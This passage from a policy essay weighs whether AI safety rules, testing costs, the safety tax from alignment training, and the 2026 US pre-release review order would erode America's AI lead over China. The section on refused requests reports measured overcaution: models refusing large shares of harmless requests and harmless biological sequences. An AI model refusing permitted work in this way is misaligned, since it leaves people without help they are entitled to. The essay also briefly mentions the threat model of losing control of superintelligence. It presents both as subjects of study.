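Later work suggests the opposite. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, summarise a model in which revealing capabilities reduces risk, unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. One reason, according to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, is that a player who overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability. An American government that believed China had nearly caught up, when China was really six months behind, would give up more safety than it needed to.

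### Dangerous laggards, and safety research that backfires

The teams in Armstrong's model choose once, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), two states choose again in every period. Each state's knowledge rises by chance from level 1 to level 3, where the technology is safe and reliable. Until then a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or (at level 2) deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

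The leader can be cautious if the laggard is only moderately hostile or too far behind to have much chance of winning. Such a laggard waits unless it catches up, and the leader deploys a safer version or nothing. A hostile and fairly capable laggard instead risks deploying early. A leader that waits may then lose the race or be harmed by a disaster the laggard causes, so it has a reason to deploy early and may regret holding back alone.

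A tie can be safer than a gap in that situation. A developer that catches up can get the same performance from a technology it now understands better, so it no longer needs to gamble. Some support comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which human players' unsafe choices followed the state of the race more than the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk. However, the experiment varied a private risk, and people in a laboratory game are a poor substitute for governments.

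Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can make a race more dangerous. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard holds back while it is behind. Above about 20%, the leader also holds back, and both states use only the weaker version if they draw level.

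Research that cut the risk of the powerful version from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy a version they had been avoiding, and the overall chance of disaster would rise. Cutting the risk almost to zero would make the race safer. Small gains are more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states are already willing to deploy the powerful version.

This finding weakens the case for treating safety research as an obvious no-regret measure, because a country could regret a modest advance that made both sides bolder. The finding applies to knowledge that makes a risky version safer to use, and applies less to a test that stops a flawed model from being released. But such a test might have a similar effect if passing it made a government overconfident.

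### The safety tax and the price of computing power

Jensen and colleagues model players who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

performance: p = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety: s = A × (computing power for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds against a disaster, A and B are measures of productivity, and α and β describe how well safety and performance respond to more computing power. The important number is θ, the safety tax. If θ is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe. θ can also be negative, for example if customers buy only products that are both capable and safe, as they might with self-driving cars.

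Doubling both kinds of computing power multiplies a player's s by 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, the odds against a disaster fall by 29% if θ is 2 and rise by 19% if θ is 0.5. Among identical players, more expensive computing power makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 here.

Prices can also differ between players. A very large subsidy to one player makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely if the rivals cut corners to keep up. Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitor also often lowers safety.

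American limits on chip sales work similarly, because they raise the cost of computing power for China alone. By analogy, they would improve safety most reliably if they gave American developers a commanding advantage. Even then, Jensen and colleagues warn, the result assumes that players care only about winning. A leader that valued performance for its own sake might use the advantage to improve performance further. Jensen and colleagues also tested their claims on many sets of numbers but did not prove them.

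In this model, using extra computing power for safety never reduces a player's chance of winning, because the player can always buy more at the going price. The player can regret only the money spent. This fits a rich company with access to plenty of chips. If chips are scarce, using some for safety leaves fewer for the company's next AI model.

### Rivals that can respond to each other's pace

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), presents the most useful of the 2025 and 2026 models for this question because its players can keep adjusting to each other. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Under the model's assumptions, a wider gap between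 capability and safety knowledge never lowers the danger. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

They summarise the danger of racing as a single rate of disaster, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

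upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms get if they race together instead of keeping pace with safety. The upper cutoff is the extra growth a firm gets by racing when its rival's path stays the same. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

Below 0.5, permanent joint restraint cannot last, because either firm gains by abandoning it. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Above 1, universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. A leader then gains from pausing briefly at the safety threshold even if its rival never slows, so it does not regret pausing alone.

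Their example for the middle range has a hazard of 0.9 and a leader with a small lead. If the leader slows until its rival catches up and then races again, while the rival races throughout, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The leader regrets slowing down, but loses only 1.5%. If the rival would instead join the leader in pacing after catching up, the same slowdown leads to lasting safety and is the better choice.

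These hazards are very high. With time measured in years, a hazard of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster within a year, and a hazard of 1 means 63%. But the profit figures are only illustrative, and halving α and β would halve both cutoffs. The firms also count only their own lost profits, and would find it easier to hold back if they cared about harm to anyone else.

Information about a rival has a different effect here than in Armstrong's model, because these firms can use it to reward restraint by matching it. Armstrong's teams can use it only to decide how far to cut safety. When firms can hide new models until release, a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, pacing may then survive only if cheating is discovered quickly. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal progress.

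*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds uncertainty about whether racing works. In its model, a country that races cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.85 to improve its chance of beating a rival that has paused. If the two start even and progress is fairly predictable (an uncertainty of 0.1 on the model's scale), the racing country's chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%. With an uncertainty of 1, it rises only to 54%. A country that pauses while its rival races therefore loses less when the winner is harder to predict.

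### When winning is itself dangerous

Advocates of racing often treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other side does, so a country always regrets holding back alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this view and rejects it, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) also reject it in *The Manhattan Trap*, but they start from its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence (an AI far beyond people at nearly all mental tasks) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their survival first. They argue that rivals might therefore attack before the system was finished. Its makers might also lose control of it, and even if they did not, it would give a few people enough power to end American democracy.

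They conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but each would race if it expected the other to. Applied to the United States, their illustrative payoffs are:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 | 0 |
| United States races | 2 | 1 |

The United States' regret is 1 point if it holds back while China races, and 8 points if it races while China holds back. Restraint therefore has the higher expected payoff if the chance of Chinese restraint is above about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to exceed 50%. If winning alone were worth more than mutual restraint, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman say that their conclusion needs only a mild preference for mutual restraint, but the confidence each side needs in the other depends heavily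 on how strong that preference is.

They also describe a case in which a rational government would build the system. The government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it goes ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which coming second seems infinitely bad and even the prospect of a shared catastrophe no longer restrains anyone.

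But the government also has options between building at full speed and giving up. If safety work cut the risk of losing control from 10% to 7% but added a 2% chance that China got there first, the total risk would be about 8.9%. Even a government that fears losing the race as much as losing control should do this work, as long as the added chance of a Chinese victory stays below about 3.2%.

The prospect of attack also affects the value of a lead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would sabotage a state that came close to dominance. Fudenberg and Koh cite the paper as outlining how the threat to data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman expect similar attacks, by hacking, conventional weapons or even limited nuclear strikes. They add that secrecy would not solve the problem,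 because China can keep up by stealing the research if its spies can get into an American project, and has more reason to attack if they cannot.

If this is right, coming second is less final, because the loser can still stop the winner. The stake in the earlier expected-loss formula is then smaller, so a delay can be worthwhile even if it prevents fewer accidents. However, a long lead, which gives the leader room for caution in Armstrong's formula, might provoke an attack.

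The threat could also fail, because a rival would have to notice the danger in time, know what to hit and expect any retaliation to stay limited. Katzke and Futerman assume the project would need huge data centres that are easy to see, and concede that training spread over many sites would make control harder. Nobody has tested the threat, so it would be rash to worry less about losing a lead because of it.

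### What the models leave out

All these results depend on numbers the modellers chose. In Armstrong's model, for example, a lead of 0.4 can result in any safety level from 0.4 to full safety, depending on the enmity between the rivals, and nobody has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing. The models can show which factors matter and in which direction, but they cannot establish how likely a disaster is.

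Most of these models also assume that a disaster hurts everyone equally, whoever causes it. Stafford and colleagues tried a version in which it harms only the state responsible. Their main results held, but a leader no longer had any reason to deploy early to prevent its rival's accident.

The same change makes a large difference to Armstrong's formula. If a leader's failure leaves the follower unharmed and free to take the prize, worth 1, the follower gains from letting a careless leader go first. The leader's maximum safety level then rises to (1 + lead) ÷ (1 + enmity). With a lead of 0.4, the maximum is 0.93 instead of 0.8 at an enmity of 0.5, and 0.7 instead of 0.4 at an enmity of 1. In this variation, at least, assuming a shared disaster overstates the pressure to reduce safety.

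The models of Armstrong, Stafford, Jensen, and Fudenberg and Koh also leave out copying, since each player advances by its own efforts. They therefore overstate how much ground a developer loses by delaying alone if, as ChinaTalk argues, an American delay slows Chinese developers too. Protection against theft also doesn't fit a model in which every precaution slows the developer who takes it. For measures that do slow the developer, we most need to know the length of the delay, because it determines whether a six-month American lead counts as 2 or as 0.5 on Armstrong's scale.

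## Estimates and measurements of what safety work costs a developer

Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten in late 2025 that safety rules would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model. His short calculation covers the main duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. As he describes them, the largest developers must publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or help create biological weapons, and tell the government if so.

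Alexander based his estimate of testing costs on METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run similar tests on public models. He estimated their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year, then raised the total to $25 million because companies pay higher salaries. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25–75 billion to train, so testing would be about a thousandth of the lower figure. The laboratory staff he consulted suggested raising this tenfold, to 1%, to allow for complexity, personnel and delay. Alexander added another 1% for what campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and technology to verify chips' locations. If the United States has ten times China's computing power, losing 2% would leave it with 9.8 times as much.

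IFP's estimates imply that each doubling of computing power corresponds to a little over three months, so losing 2% sets a developer back about three days. Alexander assumes that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, which would make the setback three to six days.

The step from 0.1% to 1% is the weakest. It relies on informal conversations and expresses delay as a monetary cost. A rich company can buy more chips but can't recover lost time, so knowing the length of the delay would be more useful here than a percentage.

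### Checking the inputs

Alexander's forecast of $75 billion for GPT-6 was much higher than the cost of earlier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the cost of GPT-3's training run at $2.1 million and GPT-4's at $41 million, and quotes a prediction of about $10 billion for the generation after the models of 2024. It counts the cost of a run separately from the cost of the chip cluster used for it. Companies use a cluster for many runs, so Alexander's figure may include hardware that will outlast the model.

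The table below uses Alexander's estimates of $25 million for testing alone and $250 million with staff and delay included, and varies only the cost of the training run. The last column assumes that the full amount comes out of the developer's budget for computing power.

| Cost of the training run | Testing alone | With staff and delay | Resulting setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | 0.03% | 0.3% | half a day |
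| $25 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 1.4 days |
| $10 billion | 0.25% | 2.5% | 3.6 days |
| $1 billion | 2.5% | 25% | 6 weeks |

Alexander's conclusion therefore still holds for a run that costs less than half his lower figure. It fails for a $1 billion run only if a developer that small has to pay for the same testing as the largest developers.

Alexander estimated the two non-profits' budgets himself rather than taking them from their accounts. An error would matter little, because doubling both budgets would raise testing only from 0.1% to 0.2% of the cost of a $25 billion training run.

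His tenfold American advantage still looks reasonable. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the 2026 ratio between nine and twelve to one, while IFP estimates 16 to one for the leading laboratories. A 2% loss lowers a ratio of 9 to 8.8 and a ratio of 16 to 15.7, and the setback is three days in both cases.

The allowance for future audits is harder to check, and Alexander admits he doesn't know the details of what campaigners will propose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) advocates audits in which outsiders assess a company's systems and practices and verify its safety claims, with deep access to non-public information. Such an audit takes much more work than testing a released model, because the company's staff have to find documents, arrange secure access and answer questions.

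In January 2026 the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed state commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees, assessments and penalties would generally cover. If five companies equally split an annual cost of $50 million, each would pay $10 million a year, or 0.04% of the cost of a $25 billion run. The office also warned that companies might respond by changing their research or investment in California, but called this effect uncertain.

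### Compliance estimates from governments and analysts

Official estimates tend to count what a rule costs the government rather than what it costs developers. A fiscal analysis of SB 53 from the California Legislature lists unknown but potentially significant costs to the Labor Commissioner, who would enforce the whistleblower rules, and to the University of California, which might have to run a public computing platform. Another analysis from the Legislature, written after the bill was amended in September 2025, summarised the developers' duties as publishing safety frameworks, disclosing transparency reports and reporting critical safety incidents. These duties take staff time, but they don't make a company wait for permission to release a model.

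In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, proposed that developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters report to it every quarter. According to *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), by the technology trade association CCIA, the bureau expected the reporting to take 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. That is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's work. CCIA still considered quarterly reports too burdensome and asked for one or two a year, and for 60 days to answer follow-up questions.

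The highest estimates come from Europe. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that complying with the European Union's AI Act could make up as much as 17% of an AI system's total cost, and a later estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system. The 17% figure doesn't apply to the largest models. A bill of €400,000 would be 17% of the cost of a €2.4 million product, but less than 0.002% of the cost of a €25 billion training run. Even if a leading American developer lost 17% of its computing power, it would be set back by a little under a month.

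A year before Alexander, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024) reached a similar figure, estimating that mandatory tests before release would cost less than 0.5% of upfront training costs. Wilson (2024), one of the center's analysts, gave the underlying figures in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*. She put the cost of a high-quality set of tests at $235,000, which was 0.12% of the estimated $191 million for training Google's Gemini and 0.3% of the $78 million for GPT-4.

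Alexander's estimate of the cost of testing is about a hundred times Wilson's, but it is also about 0.1% of the model's cost because he assumes a far more expensive model. The agreement is weak evidence, since both are rough calculations by people who favour safety rules and neither uses a developer's accounts. The cost of GPT-4 is also uncertain, as Wilson's figure is nearly twice the $41 million in the other estimate.

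### Krishnan's objection, and the lack of measured delays

Rohit Krishnan's main objection in Strange Loop Canon is that these estimates all measure the wrong thing. He argues that they would be accurate only if the evaluators worked separately from everyone else, whereas in a real company review creates "coordination friction", which slows every round of trial and error.

Krishnan's example is Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, and has doubled since before the Covid pandemic. He says the strain it puts on the business is far greater than 2.5%, but that the lawyers may well prevent enough trouble to be worth it, and that Facebook presumably thinks so.

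The example makes hidden costs plausible, but Krishnan doesn't measure the strain at Facebook or at an AI company. Alexander multiplied the direct cost by ten to account for some friction, so the disagreement is over whether ten is enough.

The effect of friction also depends on what it reduces. A developer that always has 2% less computing power stays about three days behind where it would have been. But if its people work 2% more slowly, it loses another week every year. With a 25% slowdown, it would lose three months a year, and a six-month lead over Chinese developers would disappear in two years if they kept up their pace. Friction on that scale would be decisive. Krishnan's argument depends on evidence of something like it, which a count of lawyers doesn't provide.

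Krishnan also suspects that the brilliant young researchers AI companies want to hire would dislike extra compliance work. A reader replied that most of the strong researchers he knows want to build advanced AI with some care, and that many have moved to Anthropic, so a company that ignored safety would probably gain no hiring advantage. In a further exchange at Strange Loop Canon, Krishnan answered that most of them still wouldn't want to do much compliance work. The reader replied that compliance for the most advanced models, for example under the EU's AI Act, is mostly research-like testing that people are generally happy to do. These are all personal impressions, but the last point suggests that the type of rule matters, since researchers may prefer designing a difficult test to filling in a quarterly form.

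Direct evidence on delay would be more informative than any of these analogies. The 90-day and 30-day windows in debates about government review limit the wait but don't show how long tests take. Release dates don't help much either, because a company may hold back a finished model for lack of chips or to fix faults unrelated to safety. A proper measurement would need the dates when the model was ready and when testing began and ended, along with some record of what the engineers did in the meantime.

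In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) timed one small part of the work, the extra training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. They reported that training a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples took 10 to 15 minutes on eight advanced Nvidia chips. That excludes the time spent writing the examples, checking the results and arguing about them, where Krishnan would expect the delay to arise.

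Wilson points out that American security agencies can get models through private partnerships before the public does. Even a pre-release test that took months could therefore cause almost no delay in military use.

### Chip exports as a yardstick for a decisive cost

For comparison, Alexander cites the proposed sale of advanced American chips to China, which he says could reduce the American advantage in computing power from about 30-fold to 1.7-fold. His numbers come from the Institute for Progress, which projects a 31-fold advantage for 2026 without exports or smuggling. That advantage would fall below fourfold if the government allowed exports of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's flagship chip. In the most aggressive scenario, where other American companies also sell comparable chips, China would add 1.1 times as much computing power as the United States.

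A fall from 30 to 1.7 is just over four halvings. By the same conversion as before, that amounts to more than 13 months, which is longer than the present American lead. Safety rules would have to use up 94% of American computing power to have the same effect, and about 72% even to erase a six-month lead. The conversion is very rough for changes this large, and IFP's ratios describe the chips added in one year, so the effect on each country's total would be smaller at first. But the gap between 2% and 72% is wide enough to allow for large errors.

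The American government has since moved partway towards such sales. In November 2025 it decided not to allow exports of the B30A. In December, according to an editor's note in the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), Semafor reported that the Commerce Department would allow exports of the H200, a chip from Nvidia's previous generation. In January 2026 the government issued rules that let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sells in the United States. AI Frontiers calculates that this cap could be as high as two million chips. Actual sales may be far lower. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that Congress was meanwhile taking more interest in restricting China's remote access to advanced chips, and describes the result as mixed signals.

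China could not easily replace these chips with its own. The Hudson Institute cites an IFP estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Export decisions can therefore change the ratio of computing capacity between the two countries in a way that testing costs cannot.

### What safety training does to a model's abilities

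Safety work can also make a model less capable. Developers usually finish a model by training it on examples of how to behave, including harmful requests paired with refusals, and this training can damage abilities unrelated to those requests. Researchers call this loss a safety tax too.

Huang and colleagues studied s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of working before it answers. They tested it on mathematics and science before and after training it further on 1,000 safety examples. One set of examples contained blunt refusals with very little thought, and the other, from a collection called SafeChain, contained refusals that followed long reasoning.

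Training on blunt refusals cut the share of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but it also lowered the average reasoning score from 63.4 to 32.5, below the 40.8 the model scored before it was trained to reason. Training on reasoned refusals lowered the score only to 56.3, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the requests. In another model, LIMO, the same reasoned refusals took eight points off a science test without reducing harmful answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

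Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, found an even larger loss in a smaller model from the same family. They suspected that the training examples, which another model or a person had written, pushed the model towards an unfamiliar way of reasoning. They therefore had the model rewrite the examples in its own words before it was trained on them. The reasoning tests in the two studies overlap only partly, so the scores are comparable only within each model.

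| Model and safety examples | Reasoning score, before and after | Harmful answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, blunt refusals | 63.4 → 32.5 | 60.4% → 0.8% |
| 32 billion, SafeChain | 63.4 → 56.3 | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| 7 billion, blunt refusals | 57.8 → 18.5 | 55.1% → 1.2% |
| 7 billion, blunt refusals, rewritten | 57.8 → 48.7 | 55.1% → 1.9% |
| 7 billion, STAR-1 examples | 57.8 → 40.7 | 55.1% → 17.1% |
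| 7 billion, STAR-1, rewritten | 57.8 → 44.1 | 55.1% → 4.8% |
| 7 billion, R1-ACT examples | 57.8 → 21.1 | 55.1% → 40.0% |
| 7 billion, R1-ACT, rewritten | 57.8 → 42.3 | 55.1% → 39.9% |

Rewriting recovered 30 of the 39 points lost to blunt refusals, but only about 3 of the 17 lost to the STAR-1 examples. A large loss of reasoning ability doesn't guarantee much safety. With R1-ACT, the model lost more than half its reasoning score and still gave harmful answers to 40% of the requests on this test, although it did very well on three other tests.

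A different remedy limits how much the training can change. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and learns a small correction:

new weights = old weights + (α/r) × B × A

Here B and A are thin tables of numbers, r is their width, and α sets the size of the correction. If a layer's weights form a 4,000 by 4,000 table, ordinary training can change all 16 million weights independently, while LoRA with r equal to 1 adjusts only 8,000 numbers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that refusing harmful requests is simple enough to learn with such a small correction, while reasoning depends on many weights that are better left unchanged.

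When tested with blunt refusals on models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, this method made them about as safe as ordinary training did and kept their reasoning scores close to the original. A few scores fell slightly, including the 14-billion model's coding scores, while the 7-billion model improved. The tests did not include jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its training. The method did not work well on a model without reasoning training.

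Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train for safety and reasoning together. At each step, their method calculates one change that would make the model safer, s, and another that would make it reason better, q. If the two conflict, it removes the part of s that works against q:

corrected s = s − (s·q ÷ |q|²) × q, whenever s·q is negative

For example, if q is (1, 0) and s is (−1, 2), the corrected s is (0, 2), which keeps the gain in safety and removes the harm to reasoning. The protection is only approximate, because the calculation holds for very small steps and real training steps are larger.

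Average scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge barely changed, going from 65.5 to 64.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 73.4 to 73.8 for a 14-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8. For the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues reported a fall from 86.6 to 85.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They say the method effectively eliminates the safety tax, but some losses don't show in the averages. On one coding test, the 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 39.8 to 33.7.

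The reported losses from other recent methods are also small. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a stronger form of safety training lowered MMLU scores by 0.9 to 3.0 points compared with a standard form. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding examples of well-behaved AI to a model's initial training data had a marginal effect on general ability.

Surveys of this research differ on whether some loss is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss, and notes that a slight loss remained after the remedies it reviewed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable. The newer experiments favour the second approach. The loss ranges from 39 points to almost nothing depending on the method,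 so no single number can represent the safety tax.

Most of these models are much smaller than the ones that determine the American lead, and large companies use more elaborate training. Still, the results show that a careless method can destroy everything a model gained from learning to reason, which would be a decisive loss if a developer had no alternative. But the remedies are public, and Chinese developers can use them too. Sun and colleagues work mainly at Zhejiang University and Chinese companies, and trained their largest model on 1,024 Huawei chips. The safety tax changes the lead only to the extent that American developers lose more capability to it than Chinese developers do.

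### Refused requests

A model that refuses a harmless request may still be able to answer it. Refusals annoy customers and can reduce sales, but the developer can keep using the model without those restrictions for its own research, or offer a less restricted version to customers it trusts. A loss of ability is harder to reverse, because it affects every user, including the developer.

Safety training made Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model refuse far more harmless requests, even though its average ability hardly changed. On harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer program, its refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding examples of harmless requests to the training reduced false refusals to 22.3% but also lowered the average safety score from 99.0 to 96.1. A model trained on SafeChain refused only 2% of the harmless requests, but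 its safety score was just 59.3.

Commercial models vary just as widely. *BioFirewall* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of harmless biological sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 with 6.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 with none. Sonnet's extra refusals added little protection, since it refused 82.8% of the toxin sequences and Opus refused 76.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

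Developers also run separate filters that block dangerous conversations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's newer filter adds about 1% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the system costs 40 times less to run than a baseline filter and refuses 0.05% of real traffic. These are the developer's own figures. The refusal rate is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about anything sensitive, so a biologist may be refused far more often.

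### Safety work that companies would do anyway

Developers would spend some of this money even without safety rules. Krishnan writes that the major laboratories already spend enormous sums on testing, monitoring and research into making models behave. He considers much of this work ordinary engineering that a company could call "product". Customers want a model that follows instructions, doesn't invent facts and doesn't flatter them. A law that requires such work adds only the cost of the paperwork and of any work the company would otherwise have skipped. It also adds less safety than its text suggests, because the company would have done some of the required work anyway.

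Some of this work may even help American companies compete. Krishnan thinks Western developers are much better at the late stages of training that make a model pleasant to use, and that the products of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi lag further behind than their underlying models do. Wilson argues that safety tests would encourage businesses to adopt AI, just as people fly and buy food because they trust the tests behind both. In 2024, she noted, only 5% of American businesses were using AI and 39% of Americans said they would trust it at work. Those figures show that trust was low, but not that mandatory testing would have raised it.

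## Government review of models before release in China and the United States

China and the United States have both asked AI developers to show them new models before public release, and the results are better evidence of how long review delays a release than an estimate based on a testing budget. China has required tests before release since 2023. The United States has invited companies to a voluntary review since June 2026, after a dispute over whether officials should have 90 days with a model, 30 days or two weeks.

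### How 90 days became 30

The American dispute began with Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the model's release for this reason. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the news alarmed officials in Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump calls off AI executive order* describes an urgent meeting that month, called by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, to warn the heads of Wall Street banks about the model.

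CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, began working with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Companies often gave CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none so that it could test directly for dangerous abilities.

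The planned executive order would involve the intelligence and cybersecurity agencies in the review and set its length. An early draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The May draft made it voluntary and allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that some industry officials wanted 14 days.

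Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), citing Semafor, says that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks each called him between the previous night and that morning. They argued that even a voluntary 90-day window would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. Trump cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand and told reporters that he did not want to endanger the lead over China.

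Not everyone in the industry shared their view. OpenAI's chief lobbyist had broadly supported the original order, although OpenAI's models would have been among the first to face the wait. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, told the Associated Press that testing the most capable models was a reasonable idea but might slow things down a great deal.

### The terms of the signed order

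Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for the decision while a model is still under development, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days. The government also helps to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The section setting out this process rules out any mandatory licence or clearance.

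The order's 30-day period ends when the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than the 30 days that many news reports describe. The 30 days are counted back from a date the developer has planned, and the order gives no agency the power to postpone that date. A developer that has a model ready for testing a month before its planned release could therefore take part without delaying that release.

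Sacks, one of the best-known critics of AI regulation, made much the same point. In CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, he calls the cut from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because laboratories could now comply without delaying releases. He thus treated a 30-day review as a trivial burden. He objected to the length of the review in the May draft, which is a much weaker position than claiming that the country could regret any review at all.

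Sacks also expected the order to cover only models that make a large jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not incremental new versions. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), however, advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30-day wait.

### What 14, 30 and 90 days amount to

The table compares the three windows with a lead of four, six or nine months. It assumes the worst case, in which every day of review delays the United States by a day. The last column uses the earlier invented example, with a 30% chance that China is racing and a lead equally likely to be anything from zero to eight months.

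| Length of review | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 9-month lead | Expected loss, as a share of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 11% | 8% | 5% | 1.7% |
| 30 days | 25% | 16% | 11% | 3.7% |
| 90 days | 74% | 49% | 33% | 11.1% |

None of the windows is longer than even the four-month lead, but a 90-day window would use up about half of a six-month lead. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks therefore had a reasonable case against the May draft if the whole window was lost time. Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 lowers the expected loss by more than seven percentage points. Cutting it further to 14 days would lower the loss by only two more points and leave testers with less than half the time.

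These figures are for a single delay. If a company releases four models a year and holds each one back for 30 days, its customers are always 30 days behind where they would have been. But if the company can't start work on its next model until the review ends, the delays would add up to 120 days a year, and Chinese developers who kept up their pace would erase a six-month lead in about 18 months.

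### Whether a wait for release slows development

The order affects release, not training, and a developer can use the model for its own research during the review. The review should therefore delay capability progress much less than it delays public release.

Review before release may set a company back somewhat. The company earns nothing from customers who can't use the model yet and can't learn from how they would use it. Review also occupies skilled staff. When CAISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington and kept them there to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This is a small example of the friction that Krishnan says budgets leave out, but occupying a few experts for a few weeks slows a company far less than the 25% that would threaten the lead.

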